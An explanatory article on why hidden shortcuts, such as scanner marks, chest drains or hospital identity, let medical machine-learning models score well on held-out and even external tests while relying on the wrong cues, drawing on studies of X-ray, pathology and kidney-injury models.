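# Why hidden shortcuts make machine-learning models hard to validate in medicine and other high-stakes settings

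## What is a hidden shortcut, and in what ways can it be hidden?

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such programs, called models, to look for disease in scans and to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. Lenders use them to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate who will commit another offence. Validation means checking whether a model does its job well enough for people to rely on it. A model that takes a shortcut gives right answers for a wrong reason, for example because it recognises the hospital that took an X-ray rather than the disease in the lungs. Shortcuts make validation hard because, as long as the shortcut keeps working, the test results look like those of a good model.

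### Training a model and scoring it

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which sort cases into classes, such as X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Developers train them on past cases, often many thousands, each with a label that gives the answer. The training procedure repeatedly runs each X-ray through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error slightly. The procedure doesn't specify what pneumonia is or where in the image to look, so the model can learn any pattern that lowers the error. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird classifier that receives images and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

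A model could lower its error by memorising the training cases, so developers set aside a random part of the data and test the model on that part, in what is called a held-out test. Because the split is random, the held-out cases are statistically similar to the training cases.

Suppose that a hospital group trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from its two sites, an emergency hospital where pneumonia is common and an outpatient clinic where it is rare. The emergency hospital's machine also prints a small white triangle in the corner of every image. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the group flags anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Eight held-out patients might look like this:

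| Patient | Pneumonia | Triangle on image | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.92 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.81 | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.64 | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | 0.35 | no |
| 5 | no | yes | 0.70 | yes |
| 6 | no | no | 0.40 | no |
| 7 | no | no | 0.22 | no |
| 8 | no | no | 0.10 | no |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, also three of four. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.3, the model would flag all four ill patients but also two healthy ones, so specificity would drop to 50%.

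The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ill patient scores higher in thirteen of the table's sixteen such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

The flags also match the triangle column exactly. The model may have found signs of pneumonia in three patients and misread a fourth, or it may have found four triangles. Sensitivity and specificity are the same either way, so the second possibility would go unnoticed until someone thought to look at the triangles.

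### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

The best-known shortcut was used by a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) reported the experiments that explained the performance. When Pfungst showed Hans number cards, 98% of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present could see the card. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right if the questioner was in view and 6% if not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the number they expected. Once Pfungst knew this, he could control the answers. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but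 kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

Hans's ordinary performances resembled a held-out test. The questions changed, and sometimes the questioner did too, but Hans could still see a person who knew the answer, so he could still use the cue. Even a deliberate check could miss the cue. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could say whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 tests. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would conclude that Hans needed no visual signs.

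*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Much later work starts from this definition. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only images that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish between these rules.

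Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts as rules, but it is often easier to talk about the cue that a rule uses. A shortcut is then a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model should base its output on, so it can stop predicting the label. The triangle and the head jerk are both examples. A shortcut is hidden if the people checking the model do not know about it, and in the case of the head jerk, even the people who made it did not know.

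### Confounders, leakage, overfitting and shift

Researchers often use related terms interchangeably. Müller and Berens (2026) note in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that researchers describe one phenomenon as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behaviour. The two-site example helps to distinguish these terms.

The site is the *confounder*. It affects the image through the triangle, and it is correlated with the label because the emergency hospital sees more pneumonia. The triangle is the resulting shortcut. Painting out the triangle would leave the confounder in place, and the model might then recognise the site by the contrast of the image. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish links that exist in the world from links created by how the data were gathered. Emergency patients are sicker than clinic patients almost everywhere,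 which is a link of the first kind. The triangle, which one machine happens to print, creates a link of the second kind. Adding images from fifty more hospitals would make the triangle nearly useless as a cue, but signs that a patient came in as an emergency would still predict pneumonia.

*Label leakage* can create a shortcut without a confounder. Suppose a radiologist drew arrows on some archived X-rays to mark suspicious shadows. The arrows are there only because someone already suspected the answer, so they predict the label very well in the archive, but they will be missing from the new X-rays that the model has to read. Leakage in a wider sense, covering eight types of error, is common. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found it in 294 papers across 17 fields.

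The held-out test does catch *overfitting*. If the model has memorised that the training patient with a bent rib had pneumonia, this won't help with new patients, and the score will drop. A model that relies on the triangle will still score well, because the held-out images have triangles too.

*Distribution shift* is a change in the cases, not a fault in the model. The group might buy a machine that prints no triangle, or it might move its lung ward to the clinic, so that the sickest patients' images no longer have one. In the second case, the link between triangle and disease would reverse, and a model that relied on it could do worse than guessing. Müller and Berens use such a reversal to illustrate the problem. But shift can also hurt a model that takes no shortcuts, for instance if a new machine blurs the real signs of disease. A fall in performance at a new site is therefore a reason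 to suspect a shortcut, but it does not prove there is one.

### Three ways of being hidden

A checker can be ignorant of the triangle for three quite different reasons, and they close off different checks.

The simplest way a shortcut can be hidden is that nobody recorded it. The dataset has a column for pneumonia, and perhaps columns for age and sex, but none for marks in the corner of the image. Researchers then can't compare error rates on images with and without the triangle. They also can't rebalance the training data as Müller and Berens do, by oversampling rare combinations of disease and confounder, because that requires a record of the confounder for every image.

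Many automated audits have the same need. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a package of twenty detection methods, look for shortcuts by asking whether

I(E; A | Y) > 0.

Here E is the embedding, the list of numbers into which the model condenses an image; A is a recorded attribute such as sex; and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The expression measures how much information the embedding carries about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. It can't be computed if A wasn't recorded, even if the model's code and weights are public. People can still look through the images, and some methods search for clusters of patients with unusual errors without requiring anyone to know beforehand what those patients share.

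A shortcut can also be hidden because nobody can read the model's computation. If the pneumonia model were a ten-line score sheet, one line would be "triangle: add three points", and any reader would spot it whether or not the dataset had a column for triangles. A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for images, spreads its rule over an enormous number of weights, none labeled with what it does, so a checker can't discover an unsuspected cue by reading them. The checker can still paint out the triangle, run the image again and see whether the score falls, but only if someone has already thought of the triangle. Steinmann and colleagues observe that tests of this sort generally require domain expertise to choose what to alter.

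Finally, the owner may keep the model secret, as with some commercial models that warn of sepsis. Even if such a model is simple, the hospital that buys it cannot see how it works. Secrecy also prevents checks that would be possible on a complex model, such as searching the training images for triangles. Thirteen of the methods in *ShortKit-ML* need only embeddings and recorded attributes, while the other seven need more, such as access to the model's inner layers or the training of an extra model. A hospital that receives only the model's scores can do little more than compare them with its own patients' outcomes, group by group.

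People usually use "opacity" both for models that are secret and for models that no one can interpret, which is unfortunate because the two problems have different remedies. A law or contract can require a company to disclose its model, but it can't make a deep network interpretable. Neither disclosure nor interpretability will supply a variable that is missing from the data.

### Who decides that a cue is a shortcut

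Some cues, unlike the triangle, are legitimate for one purpose and shortcuts for another. For example, doctors insert a chest drain, a type of tube, to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The drain is a shortcut for a model that should find untreated cases, but a model that checks the position of tubes needs to detect it.

A patient's history can also be a legitimate predictor in one model and a shortcut in another. The Swedish study *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* forecasts fractures among 3.5 million adults aged 50 and over from national registry data alone, with an AUROC of 0.89 at one year. Its model is meant to predict from the record. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for X-rays that drew on such variables. A doctor who orders an X-ray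 wants to know whether the bone is broken and usually knows the history already, so a score that partly repeats the history can be mistaken for independent evidence.

Age is harder still, because within a single task it can be partly a real risk factor and partly a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Some models learned from data in which patients with effusion were about eleven years older on average than those without, and others from data with the age difference removed. The researchers then compared models from the two groups for which age could be predicted from their embeddings about equally well. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% per decade in those trained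 on skewed data. So a model can contain information about age without using it as a shortcut, and a positive result on the *ShortKit-ML* criterion shows that the model contains the information, not that it relies on it.

Brown and colleagues therefore count an attribute's effect as shortcut learning if it makes performance less equal across groups without "considerably" improving performance overall. They let the user define "considerably", and that definition can determine whether an effect counts as a shortcut. With the skewed data, the models that encoded less age information had roughly half the disparity and slightly lower overall performance. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for and whom its errors affect.

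More formal definitions do not avoid this problem. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified definition in the field and list three competing ones: a shortcut is a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition assumes a "core feature" that matches the label in every case, and they prove that any model with less than perfect accuracy then has some shortcut relative to that feature. This seems too broad to be much use in medicine, where some pneumonias leave no clear shadow and some shadows are not pneumonia. Steinmann and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one between the target and any input feature outside the set of relevant features, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on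 such a correlation. Their definition requires first specifying which features are relevant, and that depends on the task. They point out that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious.

Researchers use several different standards for objecting to a cue. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and recorded why researchers objected to a cue in each, allowing more than one reason per paper. In 126 papers the reason was that the cue would not generalise to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers used causation, the textbook criterion in statistics.

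The triangle fails on all of these grounds. Age does not, because it bears on the risk of disease, doctors use it, and the link holds in most hospitals. Yet relying on age can harm a young patient who has a disease more common in older people. A faint texture that tracks disease but that no radiologist can see would fail only the test of human-likeness, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine people may want a model to do better than humans. No cue holds in every conceivable population, as Bell and Wang argue, so someone also has to choose which populations count when judging whether a cue generalises.

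Statistics can show that a cue is correlated with the label and sometimes that the model relies on it. But a legitimate sign of disease and a by-product of treatment can produce the same statistical results. Distinguishing them requires medical knowledge of whether the cue comes from the illness or from the patient's care, and whether it will be present when staff need the model's prediction. Clinicians can apply that knowledge only to cues that somebody has already noticed.

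## Why can a model score well on held-out patients while relying on a shortcut?

A held-out test estimates a model's average error rate on new patients from the same source as its training data. A shortcut usually works for these patients too, so the test can't show whether the shortcut would work elsewhere. The average can also hide patients for whom the shortcut already fails.

### What goes into the average

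Divide the patients into n groups so that each patient belongs to exactly one. If group 1 makes up a share w₁ of all patients and the model is wrong about a share e₁ of that group, and so on for the other groups, then

average error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ.

Overall accuracy weights each group of patients by its size, so a model that is wrong about every patient in a group making up 1% of the total loses just one percentage point.

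Suppose 200 of 1,000 held-out patients are ill, and a cue such as the printed triangle appears on the images of 80% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. A "cue model" flags everyone who has the cue and nobody else. It flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 40 of the 800 healthy ones, so it classifies 160 + 760 = 920 patients correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, its sensitivity 80% and its specificity 95%. Its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.875.

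Now suppose that a "lung model" ignores the cue and judges the lungs. It also finds 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, whether or not they have the cue. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are exactly those of the cue model. A larger test wouldn't tell the two models apart, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 92% accuracy they share. The margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way with 1,000 patients and about 0.2 with 100,000.

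At a second hospital, the cue appears on 5% of images from ill and healthy patients alike, so the cue model flags 10 of 200 ill patients and 40 of 800 healthy ones. Its sensitivity is 5%, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Its accuracy is 77%, lower than the 80% from calling everyone healthy. The lung model is still 92% accurate.

| Group | Share of patients, first hospital | Share of patients, second hospital | Error of cue model | Error of lung model |
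|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with cue | 16% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Ill, without cue | 4% | 19% | 100% | 20% |
| Healthy, with cue | 4% | 4% | 100% | 5% |
| Healthy, without cue | 76% | 76% | 0% | 5% |

The cue model's error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals. It does worse at the second because it misses every ill patient without the cue, and these patients make up 19% of the total there, compared with 4% at the first. Someone could therefore have detected the shortcut in the first hospital's held-out data, but only with a record of which images carry the cue. Of the 40 ill patients without the cue at that hospital, the cue model finds none and the lung model finds 32.

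D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a held-out test to a contract that covers only a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs on a particular group of patients, or on patients from elsewhere, needs other evidence.

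### Patients hidden by the average

The best-known medical case involves the chest drains that doctors use to treat collapsed lungs. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

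The AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the easier cases dominated the overall figure. A model is least useful in those cases, because someone has already found and treated a condition that can kill if left untreated.

These figures don't quite prove that the model relied on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't erase the drains and retest the model, and untreated cases might be harder to recognise for some other reason. Either way, 0.77 is the relevant number for a hospital that wants to find untreated cases.

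Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for the general problem of data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do much worse than its average. A shortcut is only one possible cause. Their model for hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the cervical ones (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone). These made up 13% of the fractures and, by those figures, more than half of the misses. The researchers attribute this to rarity and to signs that are hard to see. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, the labels were poor. The original "abnormal" label covered only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease that a radiologist later identified, and the model's AUROC for that condition was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. A weak subgroup is a reason to look for a shortcut, as is a fall in performance at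 a new site.

Developers usually compare only the groups they have on record, such as men and women. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always match those groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such comparisons can miss. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes, and tested it on 22,281 held-out images. Accuracy was 0.87 and specificity was 0.94, but sensitivity was only 0.47, so the model missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so calling every heart normal would have been about 85% accurate.

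The researchers first compared groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.60. They then used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups without using those attributes. Across these groups, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98. In one group, marked by male sex and a high body mass index, accuracy was 0.89, slightly better than the overall figure, but the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, give or take 10 percentage points.

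Some of this spread comes from the method. The clustering program used the model's own predictions, so it tended to put images with high scores together, and a group of high-scoring images will naturally show high sensitivity and low specificity. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged nearly every image. Other differences are harder to attribute to the method. Two groups had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15, though both had many tubes and other devices in their images. The 80 recorded attributes did not otherwise explain either group, or include whatever separated the two.

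Most people who check a model for shortcuts have far less information. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration that found reporting on age subgroups for fewer than 19% of the devices and any information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

### Models that tie on the test

The cue model and the lung model have the same held-out score, so the score doesn't determine which one a developer ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and illustrate it with an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well.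 But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak if D is 10, and under 5% if D is 2.

A machine-learning pipeline, the procedure that turns data into a finished model, is underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary details like the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

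In other cases, using the shortcut improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that uses the ink can beat any model that judges only the skin. Training then pushes towards the shortcut. When models with and without the shortcut score equally well, there is no such pressure, and a model could avoid the shortcut without lowering its held-out score.

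D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real pipelines are underspecified by training the same model several times with small changes, usually only to the random seed. They confirmed that the copies scored alike on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover.

Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' AUROCs differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera's set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and small samples vary more by chance, but a statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared accuracy by skin type across ten copies of a model for skin conditions, where the evidence was weaker.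 Only one of the four skin types they tested showed more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), and they call the analysis exploratory.

Unlike the other two experiments, the kidney experiment identifies a cue that some copies of the model used and others didn't. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records, and its data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Most patients have that test in the morning as part of a routine panel, but staff order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it therefore carry information about what staff already suspect.

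D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. All scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that weighs missed cases against false alarms and adjusts for how rare the injury is. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records and deleted blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients. A model trained without the timestamps did just as well on the held-out test, so the models didn't need to rely on them to score well.

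The altered records are an imperfect test, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted blood tests contain information about the patient's body as well as about the staff. Still, signals like these could change when a hospital reorganises its night shift.

A language experiment in the same paper measures reliance on a known shortcut more directly. The researchers trained 100 models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 0.960 to 0.965, but the correlation between a model's answers and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not give noticeably more or less stereotyped answers.

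Underspecification can affect simple linear models as well as large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of nearly interchangeable gene variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on participants the study classed as non-British (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

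Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found a related problem in models that predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Using records of 85,432 patients, they trained a neural network and a model built from decision trees. Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not to rise, as cancer stage increases and everything else stays the same. Both models broke this rule, in quite different ways. A shortcut may not be the cause, and the researchers mention biased selection of patients as another possibility. Whatever the cause, odd predictions for other stages would barely have affected the average error, because nearly all the patients were close to stage 2 (the average was 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3). When the researchers forced a model to follow the doctors' expectations, its performance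 didn't suffer.

Choosing the copy with the best held-out score therefore does not reliably avoid a shortcut. Stress test results also apply only to the copy tested, so retraining the model with another seed, even on the same data, means running the test again.

### Test patients who aren't really new

In the cases so far, the held-out score has been a valid estimate of average performance on similar patients, but leakage can make even that estimate unreliable. One form of leakage occurs when the training and test data aren't properly separated. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples include duplicate cases and choosing the model's inputs by checking which ones work on the test set.

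One medical scan produces many similar images, so a developer who assigns images to training and test sets at random will put most patients in both. The model can then get the label right by recognising the patient. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, found that papers that split images at random usually report accuracy above 95%, while those that keep test patients separate report 60% to 90%. The papers also differ in their tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of random splitting alone. In the images that the study's own models got most wrong, the areas that contributed most to the decision were always around the heart, not in it, so these models may have relied on a shortcut.

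Splitting by patient fixes that problem, but not leakage through an input that the model shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Held-out patients' records have that information too, so even with a perfect split, the score would greatly overstate how well the model works for patients who have no diagnosis yet.

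By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* included 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields. One review in radiology found problems in 39 of 50 papers, and one in law found them in 156 of 171. The list collects reviews that found errors, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all machine-learning papers is affected. But the errors reach prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

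Leakage can also make a complex model look better than a simple one. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such claim in their review depended on leakage, and once they corrected it, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

### Would more data solve the problem?

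Many researchers would respond by collecting more data from more places. Adding patients from other hospitals might help, but adding more from the same hospital won't, since the cue will predict disease in them just as well. If the developer in the arithmetic example pools equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, the cue model's accuracy on held-out patients drops to 84.5% while the lung model's stays at 92%. The difference between the models now shows up in the held-out test, and training favours the lung model.

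In that example both hospitals had the same share of ill patients. If the shares differ, pooling the data creates a new shortcut, because the hospital predicts the disease. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this by treating four public collections of chest X-rays as four hospitals. In one, 6.8% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and in another 1.3%. A model trained on both can lower its error by identifying which collection an image came from, even though this doesn't help it tell which patients within a hospital are ill.

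For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, the researchers trained one model on data from one hospital and another on data from both, then tested them on held-out patients from both. They measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four figures, called worst-group accuracy. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital, which should be the most favourable case for adding data. The figure was 51% when the researchers kept the total number of training images constant.

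They also checked whether the hospital shortcut caused the drops in performance. A model that guesses from the hospital should get better on patients for whom that guess is right and worse on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons where performance fell, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused most of the drops. The other ten may have another explanation.

More data still helped in over half of the comparisons, but the results depended heavily on the disease. Adding a hospital almost always helped the model detect enlarged hearts but often made it worse at detecting pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so the model relies less on the hospital cue. They also discarded images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals, which often helped but sometimes gave worse results than training on one hospital alone.

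Two hospitals may be too few to show a general pattern, but pathology offers a larger test. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on many tissue images before being adapted to specific tasks. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that an image came from. Differences in staining, among other things, can reveal the centre. A model can encode a cue without relying on it, but the researchers also traced errors in cancer classification to similar-looking images of other classes from the same centre.

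Later work measured this with a robustness index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the index is based on which images a model places close together, and is higher when biology affects this placement more than the medical centre does. The benchmark covers 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 foundation models, in which scores ran from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692, so the reply is partly right that more data goes with less dependence on the centre. But performance dropped across centres even when the researchers corrected for both staining and centre differences.

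D'Amour and colleagues found something similar with ordinary photographs. They compared a standard image classifier with a larger one pretrained on 300 million images. On pictures with artificially altered contrast, the larger model was right 46% of the time and the standard one 9%. Although the larger model was much more robust on average, copies of it that scored almost identically on normal pictures still differed noticeably on the altered ones.

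Training aimed at a specific cue may help more than simply increasing the amount of training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training against differences in stains and scanners raised the robustness index of every pathology model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. Scores levelled off near 0.9, and the models lost little of their ability to distinguish tissue types. But the researchers already knew that stains and scanners differ between centres and designed the training around those differences.

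## Why can a test at another hospital miss the shortcut?

Held-out patients come from the same source as the training data, so a natural next step is external validation, a test on patients from a different hospital, region or period. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology* makes the usual argument that a model relying on surgical clips or one scanner's noise will fail at an institution that lacks them, and it calls external validation at several centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard". Yet only 18.8% of the studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* had done any external validation.

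A test at another hospital can expose a shortcut only if the cue stops being predictive there. The test measures whether the model's performance carries over, and a model can perform well at both hospitals by relying on the same cue.

### What a pass or a fail can mean

In the earlier example, the cue model's accuracy dropped from 92% to 77% at a second hospital, where the triangle had nothing to do with disease. But a third hospital's emergency department might use the same brand of machine as the first, so the triangle would predict disease equally well there. The cue model would be 92% accurate and pass the test. At a fourth hospital, an old machine might blur the images so badly that the lung model finds only half of the ill patients. Its accuracy would drop from 92% to 86%, even though it uses no shortcut.

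| | Performance holds at the new hospital | Performance falls at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on a shortcut | The cue predicts the disease there too | The cue is missing or no longer goes with the disease |
| Model relies on signs of disease | The signs look much the same there | Images, patients or labels differ in some other way |

A test at another hospital changes the odds that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all models rely on a shortcut, and that 60% of those do worse at a new hospital, compared with 30% of the others. Then two-thirds of the models that do worse rely on a shortcut, but so do 36% of the models that don't do worse. A small drop in performance is even weaker evidence of a shortcut, because small drops are common. All six models in the review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*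 did somewhat worse on outside data.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift that could explain a drop in performance. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome doesn't. In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. In concept shift, the same inputs predict a different outcome, for instance because a new treatment has changed what happens to such patients. These shifts can happen together.

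When a model fails an external test, the cause can be hard to identify. The model in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* recognised every internal image of diabetic eye disease but none of 457 external ones, never giving the disease a probability above 0.17. The researchers attribute the failure to a colour cast and a different mix of mild and severe disease. Correcting the colours restored some of the lost performance, which could mean either that the model had used colour as a shortcut or that unfamiliar colours had obscured the signs of disease.

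Sometimes much of the problem lies in the internal score. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model with internal AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 that was right in only 64.7% of 68 cases at a clinic. Images of the same patient had been in both the training and the test data, and separating the patients properly lowered the average AUROC from 0.976 to 0.934. The share of normal cases also differed, at about 21% in the internal test and 51% at the clinic. (Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so the gap is smaller than it looks.)

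Whether a model passes can depend on which measure is used. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. In Hanoi, one model's average AUROC for ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The researchers think cleaner labels explain the rise, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports. At Stanford, the same model's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at the original threshold. Its AUROC for oedema was still above 0.82, so it ranked patients fairly well but scored almost all of those with oedema below the threshold.

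### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

As far as they knew, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) were the first to test neural networks for X-rays at outside hospitals, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

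A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out patients from the two hospitals. Much of that performance came from telling the hospitals apart. The model's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, while ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of the images from these two sources.

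In Indiana, the pneumonia model had the highest AUROC of the three models, 0.815, even though its score had dropped enough to look like a clear fail. The model trained only on NIH images scored 0.725 and the one trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.756. Both would have passed, because neither did significantly worse in Indiana than on its own held-out patients. A large drop may therefore reflect an inflated internal score more than poor performance elsewhere. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the ranking of the three models there could be due to chance.

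An experiment in the same study gives much better evidence of a shortcut. The researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept pneumonia at 5% overall and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease improved the internal score and worsened the external one.

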